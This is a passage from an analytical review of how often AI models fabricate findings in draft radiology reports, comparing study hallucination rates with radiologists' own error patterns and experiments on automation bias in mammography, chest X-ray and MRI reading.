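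To check these figures, two co-authors trained in clinical informatics, neither described as a radiologist, annotated 250 outputs by hand. The keyword software agreed with them closely, with an F1 of 0.959. The Gemini judge did worse than its F1 of 0.907 suggests, flagging 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered clean. Wang and Li attribute its poor chance-corrected agreement (a kappa of 0.150) to the scarcity of clean outputs, but so many false flags still make the judge a weak basis for the severity column.

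This also affects their best-known claim, that normal X-rays lead to the most severe hallucinations. Severe errors made up 51.9% of all errors on normal images, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% in the other groups. When severe errors are counted per output instead, only Gemini 3 Flash made them most often on normal X-rays, and Qwen2-VL made them least often there. Fabrication is clearly common on normal images, but whether it is worse than on abnormal ones depends on the model.

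The models most often fabricated lung opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung), pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, at rates of 24% to 30%. These were also the most common findings in the collection. The models most often missed a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), fractures and pneumothorax, at rates of 71% to 80%, although only 18 images had a confirmed fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. This pattern fits the language priors described earlier.

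Outputs with errors were also much longer, averaging 1,297 characters against 402 for clean ones. Wang and Li propose length as a warning sign, but it would be of limited help to a hospital in which every output is a full draft. A cut-off of 745 characters would flag 68.7% of the outputs with errors and 10.7% of the clean ones, though much of this difference comes from mixing short yes-or-no answers with long descriptions. Across all outputs, a randomly chosen one with an error is longer than a randomly chosen clean one 78% of the time. Among descriptions alone, that falls to 64.5%, where chance would give 50%.

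### Five models in an emergency department

Lim and colleagues had three thoracic radiologists judge reports on X-rays from 478 patients who had come to Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. The radiologists saw each X-ray with six reports in random order, five from AI models and one from the patient's record, without knowing which was which.

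They scored each report on RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for reviewing a colleague's work. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 an understandable miss and 3 an unacceptable one. An added "b" means the discrepancy probably matters clinically, so 3b is the worst score. They also judged whether each report was acceptable as it stood or with minor revision. Separately, the researchers compared the findings in each report with the CT.

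| Source of report | RADPEER 3b | Acceptable, at most minor revision | Hallucination | Lung opacity: sensitivity / specificity | Pleural effusion: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 60.7% / 85.1% | 43.1% / 97.5% |
| AIRead 0.2.5 (2025) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 77.8% / 70.6% | 68.3% / 92.0% |
| MedGemma 4B (2025) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 76.7% / 47.5% | 71.8% / 75.0% |
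| MAIRA-2 (2024) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 51.4% / 82.8% | 43.6% / 91.3% |
| MedVersa (2024) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 39.3% / 86.9% | 48.0% / 97.1% |
| Lingshu 7B (2025) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 16.3% / 89.1% | 21.3% / 90.2% |

AIRead did better than the hospital's own radiologists on the first two measures, and its hallucination rate looks negligible, but that rate excludes invented abnormalities. The study defines a hallucination as information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a patient's history or a measurement in centimetres. When MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that was not there, and Lingshu a breathing tube that was not there, the researchers classed both errors as false positives.

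The specificity figures include false findings that that definition leaves out. Among the 221 patients whose CT showed no lung opacity, AIRead reported an opacity in 65 (29%), MedGemma in 52% and the radiologists in 15%. Some of these will have been misreadings of real shadows on the X-ray that the CT explained differently, rather than fabrications. So AIRead's fabrication rate is probably well above 0.3%, but 29% is not a fair estimate of it either.

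Lim and colleagues measured MAIRA-2's 17.4% without three inputs the model was built to use: side views, earlier studies and the reason for the examination. They left these blank to give every model the same input. A hospital that supplied them might see fewer invented comparisons. MedGemma's reports ran to a median of 275 words, yet it hallucinated less often than three models whose reports had fewer than 50, which is another reason to doubt that length is a warning sign.

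The comparison with radiologists is less reliable than the comparison between models. The radiologists' original reports had a median length of five words. Residents wrote most of them, and a national doctors' strike then left senior staff covering the emergency department, so the human baseline may be unusually low. But some radiologists may have seen the CT before they finalised the X-ray report. The three judges also hardly agreed on which AIRead reports deserved a 3b (kappa was 0.069, where zero means agreement no better than chance). Each of AIRead's four hallucination flags came from a single judge and concerned a different report. The study's two senior authors were Soombit.ai's chief technical officer and its medical director, both shareholders, although Lim and colleagues state that a researcher with no ties to the company handled the data and the analysis.

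### What "acceptable" leaves out

In a better-known study of another Soombit.ai model, KARA-CXR, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues asked seven thoracic radiologists to judge its reports without a reference report. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* says the radiologists found 88.4% of the AI reports acceptable with at most minor revision, practically the same as the 89.2% for radiologists' reports. With no revision allowed, they accepted 66.8% of the AI reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' reports.

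The 11.6% figure can include reports that failed because of an omission and exclude reports that passed with a harmless invention, so it isn't the fabrication rate. The specificity is more informative. KARA-CXR correctly cleared 81% of the patients who had no abnormality needing attention, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists. The drafts for about one in five of these patients therefore reported a significant abnormality, about three times the radiologists' rate. But the model also caught 81.2% of the X-rays that did need attention, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists.

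### CT and MRI

Most of the evidence concerns chest X-rays, but *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), from University Hospital RWTH Aachen, used 60 X-rays, 60 CT scans and 60 MRI scans. Two radiologists picked the image from each examination that best showed the disease. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the researchers gave these images to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0, Perplexity AI, Google Vision AI, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-Med-v1.5. They asked each for the most likely diagnosis, first with the image alone and then with the patient's age, sex and symptoms.

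Two radiologists found at least one fabrication, defined as a described finding that was explicitly absent from the image, in 74.4% of the 2,520 responses. Also counting a wrong body part or type of scan as a fabrication hardly changed the total. The rate ranged from 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 to 82.8% for Perplexity AI, and was 71.7% for CT, 73.9% for X-rays and 78.3% for MRI. Giving the models patient details reduced it from 81.4% to 67.4%, though they often justified their diagnosis by the symptoms and hardly mentioned the image. Gemini 2.0's descriptions fit its own diagnosis 95.6% of the time, but the diagnosis was right in only 29.2% of cases, so a reader who checked only whether the text made sense would have approved most of its responses.

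These were old models, most of them general-purpose, and the test did not involve drafting reports. A single chosen slice also differs greatly from a full CT or MRI examination, which may contain hundreds. *MRI2Rep* (2026) comes closer to practice, with a system that writes structured reports from whole liver MRI scans. Two radiologists judged 40 of its reports mixed with 60 originals. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. Of the system's false positives, 34.1% occurred in patients whose tumours doctors had already destroyed with heat or similar treatment, because the treated tissue can resemble an active tumour. The model had not received the treatment history.

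### The rates side by side

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* cites hallucination rates for four models from a 2026 study by Eun Kyoung Hong. According to RSNA, Hong counts anything that was not in the model's input as a hallucination. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), clinicians reviewed AI reports on 22 X-ray examinations from outside the training data and found unsupported comparisons with an earlier study in eight.

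| Source | Model and date | Images and patients | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | AIRead 0.2.5 (2025) | Chest X-rays, emergency patients | Information unobtainable from one frontal X-ray | 0.3% of ratings |
| Lim and colleagues | Four open models (2024–2025) | The same | The same | 5.4–17.4% of ratings |
| Lim and colleagues | AIRead 0.2.5 (2025) | The same, only those without lung opacity on CT | Lung opacity reported | 29% of patients |
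| Hong, cited by Harrison.ai | Harrison.Rad 1 (2024) | Chest X-rays | Anything not in the input | 5.7% |
| Hong, cited by Harrison.ai | Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Chest X-rays | The same | 10.8% |
| Hong, cited by Harrison.ai | MAIRA-2 (2024) | Chest X-rays | The same | 19.3% |
| Hong, cited by Harrison.ai | MedRAX (2025) | Chest X-rays | The same | 53.8% |
| AuntMinnie | KARA-CXR 1.0.0.3 (2025) | Chest X-rays without a significant abnormality | Significant abnormality reported | 19% |
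| *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* | Research system (2026) | 22 outside X-ray examinations | Unsupported comparison | 36% of examinations |
| *CogRad* | CogRad (2026) | Two public chest X-ray collections | Clinical terms absent from one reference report | 44% |
| Wang and Li | Five text-writing models (2024–2025) | Normal chest X-rays | Any of 12 findings reported | 43–89% of outputs |
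| *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* | Seven models (used 2024–2025) | Single X-ray, CT and MRI images chosen to show disease | Finding explicitly absent from the image | 72–78% of responses, by type of image |

The rates in this table can't be meaningfully averaged because they are shares of different things (patients, reports, single clinical terms). A long report also has more chances to include a fabricated finding than a short one, and some studies had only diseased patients while others had only healthy ones. AIRead alone has entries of 0.3% and 29% from the same X-rays. The rates are closer where definitions are similar. For example, MAIRA-2 hallucinated in 17.4% of ratings in Seoul and 19.3% in Hong's study.

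Hong told RSNA that 15–20% of generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements, and Dutta, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models in diagnostic imaging*, put factual errors at about 22% of reports. These summary figures are a reasonable rough guide to chest X-ray models up to 2025, but a hospital can't base its plans on them. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a later review, avoids pooling results from different datasets and protocols, which seems the better policy.

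The table also includes no general-purpose model released after 2025. The closest newer evidence is a test in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* from July 2026, in which models classified X-rays as normal or abnormal. GPT-5.4 was right 70.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%, and the developer's own model 82.8%. Guessing would give 50%. But the developer had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens, so both may do better in ordinary use. The scores also don't separate invented abnormalities from missed ones.

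## What mistakes do radiologists make without AI?

Most mistakes that radiologists make without AI are missed abnormalities rather than reports of ones that are not there. When researchers give radiologists only abnormal images, they miss the abnormality in about 30% of them. In daily work, about 4% of their reports contain an error. These error rates are the baseline for judging AI-assisted reading, and some of their causes probably also affect how well radiologists catch fabricated findings.

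### Why the error rate is both 30% and 4%

In 1949, Leo Henry Garland, a radiologist in California, published the first of several articles on errors in radiology. According to RSNA's *Human Factors Drive Radiology Error Rates*, he found that experienced radiologists missed important findings on about 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease, reported disease on about 2% of the normal ones, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time.

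Later researchers kept finding similar rates. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) lists a 1999 study in which radiologists missed 19% of lung cancers on chest X-rays. The median missed tumour was 16 mm across, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. In another study, three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own.

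*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) concludes that radiologists' error rate has not improved in seven decades. That is hard to establish because researchers have used different cases and definitions of error, and the rates cited for academic hospitals alone range from 13% to 90%. Modern scanners also show abnormalities that Garland's films could not, so radiologists now have more abnormalities to miss.

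The gap between 30% and 4% comes partly from the denominator. Garland's own example was a set of 100 X-rays, 10 abnormal and 90 normal. A radiologist who misses three of the abnormal ones and wrongly reports disease on two of the normal ones has made five errors in 100 readings, or 5%, but has missed 30% of the patients with disease. In general:

error rate = share abnormal × miss rate + share normal × false-alarm rate

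If only 5% of the X-rays were abnormal, the same radiologist's error rate would be 3.6%, and more than half of the errors would be false alarms.

The denominator can't fully explain the difference. In a hospital where half of the X-rays are abnormal, the same miss rate would produce errors in about 16% of reports. Researchers often choose difficult cases, whereas many abnormalities in daily practice are obvious. Everyday rates also include only the errors that someone notices. Early tests of the RADPEER scale gave an error rate of 3% to 3.5%, but a reviewer who misses the same tumour as the first radiologist will score the report as correct.

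The human error closest to a fabricated finding is the false alarm. Garland's false-alarm rate of 2% is probably too low for some modern comparisons. For example, the radiologists in the Seoul study had a rate of 15% for lung opacity.

### Failing to see and failing to understand

A radiologist makes a perceptual error by not seeing a visible abnormality, and a cognitive error by seeing it but misinterpreting it. Brady attributes 60–80% of errors to perception and 20–40% to cognition. Waite and colleagues describe three types of missed abnormality that eye tracking can distinguish. In a search error, the radiologist's gaze never lands on the abnormality. In a recognition error, it lands there too briefly (less than about 0.5–1 second, depending on the type of image). In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the abnormality for longer than that but dismisses it.

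Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, instead call cognitive errors the largest group, at up to 74% for some types of imaging. Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify decision errors. These are failures of judgement, but hospitals rarely track radiologists' eyes, so reviewers usually count every missed abnormality as perceptual.

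The most widely used breakdown of radiologists' errors comes from Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*. They collected 656 US Army medical centre examinations in which a radiologist's error had delayed a diagnosis, and sorted 1,269 errors by cause. Most of the shares below come from Brady, and the rest from *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*.

| Type of error | What the radiologist did | Share of errors |
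|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | Missed a visible abnormality | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | Found one abnormality and missed another | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | Saw an abnormality but blamed the wrong cause | 9% |
| Location | Missed something outside the area of interest, often on the first or last slice of a scan | 7% |
| Satisfaction of report | Relied too much on an earlier report | 6% |
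| Prior examination | Did not consult earlier images | 5% |
| Lack of knowledge | Saw an abnormality but did not know what it meant | 3% |
| History | Worked from a wrong or incomplete clinical history | 2% |
| Technique | Missed something because of the limits of the examination | 2% |
| Over-reading | Gave a finding a significance it did not have | 1% |

Under-reading, satisfaction of search and location together make up 71% of the errors, which fits Brady's range for perceptual errors. Under-reading alone accounts for 42% of the errors, but because most examinations had more than one error, it occurred in 82% of the cases, according to Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

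The 1% for over-reading is a poor measure of how often radiologists report things that aren't there, because Kim and Mansfield looked only at delayed diagnoses, and a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test rather than a delay. The causes of the errors are also uncertain. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Errors in Radiology* that two radiologists classified the errors afterwards, and nobody can tell from a finished report whether a colleague stopped looking too soon or overlooked something.

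### Satisfaction of search

A radiologist who spots the pneumonia on the 71-year-old woman's X-ray might miss her broken rib, even though they would have seen it on an otherwise normal image. Researchers call this satisfaction of search. To test it, Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that showed an abnormality and added an artificial nodule to half of them. Radiologists missed the original abnormality more often when the nodule was present.

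The name comes from the oldest explanation, that radiologists feel satisfied after finding something and stop looking. But in that experiment, they spent as long on the X-rays with the nodule as on those without it. A later CT experiment gave this explanation more support. Readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan, a change that can't be seen from the total time alone.

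*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews two other explanations for why people miss a second target after finding a first. One is that finding a target primes people to look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when they were identical to the first, but still missed some. The other is that the first target uses up attention and working memory. People missed fewer second targets when experimenters removed the first from the screen as soon as people found it.

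There is now better evidence for early stopping than when Adamo and colleagues wrote. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in photographs of forests, some easy to spot and some hard. Eighteen radiologists at a congress in Vienna found 68.5% of the hard faces when these appeared alone, and 50.0% when the picture also contained an easy one. Among 60 people without medical training, those who searched for longer after finding an easy face found more of the hard ones. These results may not apply to tumours, and the study included less than half the number of radiologists that the researchers had calculated they needed.

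In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule did not change how accurately they detected the other abnormalities, so Kim and Mansfield's 22% may be too high for modern chest X-rays.

### Inattentional blindness

People who concentrate on one task can fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans. The last of five cases contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

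Radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla, so this experiment alone doesn't show that they overlook disease in the same way. Hults and colleagues describe a more realistic version in which 50 radiologists checked seven chest CTs for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists didn't report the mass and 15 didn't report the nodes. Years of practice did not predict who noticed the mass or the nodes.

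Hults and colleagues doubt that every such miss is inattentional blindness. Radiologists know they should watch for incidental findings, so a breast mass is not completely unexpected, and those who spotted the mass may then have looked harder for the nodes. The distinction affects the remedy, because more training may help with a finding that radiologists half expect, whereas an unexpected one may need a second reader who is given a different task.

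### Rare findings and tired readers

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. To test this in a clinic, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a separate session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the separate session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the experiment.

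The rarity of cancer in the clinic probably explains much of the gap, because a radiologist who sees hundreds of harmless shadows for each cancer learns to treat doubtful shadows as harmless. The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain it, but the clinic differed from the session in other ways, including interruptions and the consequences of calling a healthy woman back. Similarly, if researchers studying AI drafts put errors in half of them, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in a hospital where errors are rare.

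Fatigue makes radiologists less accurate, though it affects senior staff less. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists reading bone X-rays after an overnight shift missed more fractures, reported more that were not there and took longer to look at the real ones. Tired senior radiologists moved their eyes much as rested residents did. In a test with lung nodules on CT, residents became less accurate after a day of reading, but senior radiologists did not.

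Pesapane and colleagues cite a study in which residents on 12-hour night shifts had more major disagreements with the senior radiologists' final reports towards the end of the shift. The last two hours are 17% of the shift but accounted for 29% of the errors. Fatigue is the obvious reason, but a busier end to the shift could have the same effect.

### Relying on an earlier report

Radiologists usually read the previous report before or while they look at a new image, and they can adopt its mistakes. Kim and Mansfield call this "satisfaction of report" and attribute 6% of the errors they studied to it. It is a form of anchoring, in which a first opinion biases later ones towards it.

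AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* also reports that radiologists missed 196 of the 656 delayed diagnoses again on a later examination. That 30% isn't strong evidence of anchoring, because Garland's miss rate would produce about the same figure if the second radiologist had never seen the first report. A tumour that one radiologist overlooks is also likely to be harder than average to see, which would raise the rate of repeated misses even without anchoring. The 6% is more direct evidence, but it depends on the reviewers' guesses about their colleagues' reasoning.

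Pesapane and colleagues recommend that radiologists form their own view of the images before reading any earlier report. They don't advise against consulting earlier examinations, since comparison improves accuracy. Neglecting earlier images accounted for another 5% of the errors Kim and Mansfield studied.

### Proofreading the text

A radiologist can also read the image correctly but sign a report that contains the wrong words. Brady includes uncorrected voice-recognition errors among the faults that lead referring doctors to misunderstand a report. Remembering their own dictation can help radiologists catch these errors, but it may also lead them to read what they intended instead of what is on the screen.

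Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested how well doctors notice misplaced text in reports written by someone else. They gave 90 doctors, none of them radiologists, four typical reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities and suggest what to do next. In one report, the researchers had inserted a misplaced line between two sentences about the bones. For 44 doctors, the line was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 (75%) noticed it. For the other 46, it was a sentence about the pupils reacting normally to light, which belongs in a physical examination record rather than a scan report, and only 10 (21.7%) noticed it.

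Colleagues who tested the material beforehand showed that the sentence was easy to find for anyone looking for it. Most of the doctors apparently passed over it because it sounded medical and described no abnormality. Some may have noticed it but written nothing down, since the researchers had not asked about odd text. So many readers probably missed the "basilar ganglia" error for a similar reason.

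The experiment doesn't measure how well radiologists proofread their own dictation. It probably also understates how many people would notice a fabricated abnormality, because a finding like "small right pneumothorax" requires action and normal pupils don't. But a pneumothorax belongs in a chest report, unlike the sentence about the pupils, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it from the text alone.

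### What changes when the finding is already in the draft

None of these experiments tested how well radiologists check a fabricated finding against an image, so any claim about how far the effects carry over is an inference. Checking a named finding at a named place differs from searching a whole image, because a radiologist who reads "small right pneumothorax" knows to look at the edge of the right lung. Search errors should therefore be less common, and inattentional blindness should matter less because the finding is no longer unexpected.

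That advantage depends on how precise the draft is. To reject "a small nodule in the right lung" on CT, a radiologist has to look through every slice of that lung, and it usually takes longer to confirm that something is absent than to find it. The radiologists in Hollingworth and colleagues' experiment averaged 3.5 seconds to find an easy face on its own and 12.5 seconds to find a hard one, but spent 28.3 seconds on a picture with no face before moving on. A radiologist in a hurry may stop looking sooner and leave the nodule in the report.

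Knowing what to look for also changes what people see. Brady cites a 1993 study of old mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the diagnosis saw signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms, while reviewers who did know saw them on 75%. Some of the extra detections were surely cancers the first group had missed, but others may have been ambiguous shadows that looked suspicious only because the reviewers knew the outcome. A fabricated finding could create the same expectation when there is no cancer, particularly on a chest X-ray, where overlapping ribs and blood vessels can look like a nodule.

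Radiologists will probably anchor more on an AI draft than on an old report. They expect some things to have changed since an old report, but the draft describes the image they are reading, and its wording will become the final report unless they change it. Separate experiments have tested how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice.

Rarity could make a radiologist better or worse at catching fabrications. If pneumothorax is rare among a hospital's patients, a radiologist will tend to doubt a faint one, which helps if the model invented it. But if fabrications are rare, the radiologist may stop expecting them. Suppose a model fabricates a finding in 200 of 1,000 drafts and the radiologist misses 12% of the fabrications, as in the mammography session, leaving 24 in the final reports. Now suppose a better model fabricates only 20, but the radiologist has grown used to correct drafts and misses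 30%, as in the clinic. Six would remain, so a tenfold drop in fabrications would produce only a fourfold drop in errors in the final reports. The percentages come from people looking for cancer and may not apply to people checking text.

A fabricated finding can also do harm after the radiologist has caught it. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that satisfaction of search is especially dangerous when the first abnormality is a false alarm and the missed one is a cancer. A radiologist who spends a minute ruling out a pneumothorax that the draft fabricated may feel they have checked the image thoroughly and overlook a broken rib that the draft left out. The radiologist still has to search the image to find that rib, and could miss it through the usual perceptual errors.

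Eye tracking gives some indirect evidence on whether people search less when a report is already filled in. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students read 35 chest X-rays in three ways: writing freely, filling in a form, and correcting a form that an AI model had already completed. They made an average of 205 rapid eye movements across each X-ray when they wrote freely, 123 with the empty form and 97 with the completed one. The difference between the two forms was not statistically significant, so much of the drop may have come from having a fixed list of findings to grade. The readers were most accurate with the AI's form, but the model was more accurate than they were, so agreeing with it usually helped.

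## What happens to a radiologist's judgement when the AI is wrong?

When an AI tool is wrong, radiologists often make mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or rely on the lack of one, despite contrary evidence. In some experiments it cut radiologists' accuracy by half or more, and in others it had little effect. Almost all of these experiments used marks, scores or suggested categories rather than written drafts, so they are only indirect evidence about fabricated findings.

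### Two kinds of error

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aviation. Mosier and colleagues named it and divided it into two kinds of error, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). A person makes a commission error by giving up a correct judgement for a false automated cue, and an omission error by missing something because the system did not flag it.

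An AI draft can lead to both commission and omission errors. If the draft for the 71-year-old woman includes a small right pneumothorax that isn't there, and the radiologist signs it, that is a commission error. If the draft leaves out her broken rib and the radiologist therefore doesn't look for one, that is an omission error.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. A radiologist with that bias might catch more fabricated findings but would also delete correct ones.

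### Early computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. In a British trial, 50 readers (radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians) interpreted 180 women's mammograms with and without a CAD tool called ImageChecker. On average, the marks made no significant difference. But the tool had missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its failures.

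Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. The tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine mammograms unmarked and marking the wrong place on 11. Twenty readers from the trial interpreted the set with the tool's marks. Their results were so poor that the researchers then gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers.

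| Mammograms | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers, as automation bias would predict. Part of the gap may have another cause, because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women for further tests in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the tool had marked correctly, so these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain a gap of about nine percentage points but is unlikely to explain one of 25.

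Relying on the absence of a mark was reasonable. The tool placed an average of two marks per case, so a mammogram without any was unusual and probably normal. In each batch of 60 cases in the original trial, only one or two unmarked mammograms showed cancer, compared with 6 to 11 that were normal. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer, and nobody had told the readers that the tool would do worse. Of the ten readers who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

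Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less carefully, or may have seen something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. Another early CAD study, described by Patient Care, found a smaller effect. Doctors identified 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, while their results on marked cancers hardly changed.

### When the AI suggests the wrong category

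Later experiments tested more explicit advice. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes one by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

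When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the 11 inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the 11 with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the five very experienced ones. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

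The comparison also exaggerates the harm. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestion, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a cancer was missed.

A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. When the radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases, though they might have made some of these errors anyway. When they decided first and then saw the AI's category, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases. The second figure is more convincing evidence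 of automation bias because the radiologists had already reached the right answer.

### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then interpreted them again six weeks later with a commercial tool from Lunit, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases, put false marks on 14 normal mammograms, and was right in the other 32 cases.

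For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six.

The readers' eyes also paused less often on these cases, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to highlight the right area. Pesapane likewise argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explain the missed cancers.

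The change in gaze seems too small to make a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14 on its own. A difference of 0.03 pauses per second is about one pause fewer in a 30-second reading. The other explanation from the CAD research probably matters too. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. If so, telling radiologists to search the whole image would solve only part of the problem.

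### When the AI reports something that isn't there

The 14 normal mammograms with false marks are closer to fabricated findings. On these, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region for recall when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had placed three false marks on the image.

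Hall's conclusion that false-positive marks pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgement is too optimistic. Even with the AI, the typical reader wrongly recalled about six in ten of these women. The readers had also found the images suspicious before they saw any marks, so the AI had little room to worsen their judgement. The scores may have helped too. In AuntMinnie's example they were only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and a reader might reasonably take a score of 10 as a sign that the region was harmless. A line in a drafted report, such as "small right pneumothorax", has no such score beside it.

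A better test would use images that radiologists usually judge normal when they read without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without software that marks aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Ten scans had at least one false mark. The radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was in each segment of artery.

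Without the software's marks, the three least experienced radiologists rated an aneurysm as "certainly not present" in 63.3% of the places the software wrongly marked. With the marks, that fell to 23.3%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, up from nine. The three most experienced radiologists gave the "certainly not present" rating 63.3% of the time with or without the marks. Among those with moderate experience, the rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, but the change was not statistically significant.

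Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A fabricated finding that a radiologist doubts could therefore still lead to an unnecessary test.

Individual radiologists can differ just as much. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists chest X-rays with boxes around possible nodules. On 12 normal X-rays, the researchers placed a false box over something easily mistaken for a nodule, such as overlapping ribs. One radiologist read seven of the 12 correctly without boxes but only two with them. The other two read all 12 correctly without boxes; with them, one read 11 correctly and the other 10.

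| Experiment | What readers judged correctly | Without AI | With a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Normal mammograms | 87% | 92% |
| Taib and colleagues | Normal mammograms | 21% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues, least experienced | Arteries rated "certainly" free of an aneurysm | 63% | 23% |
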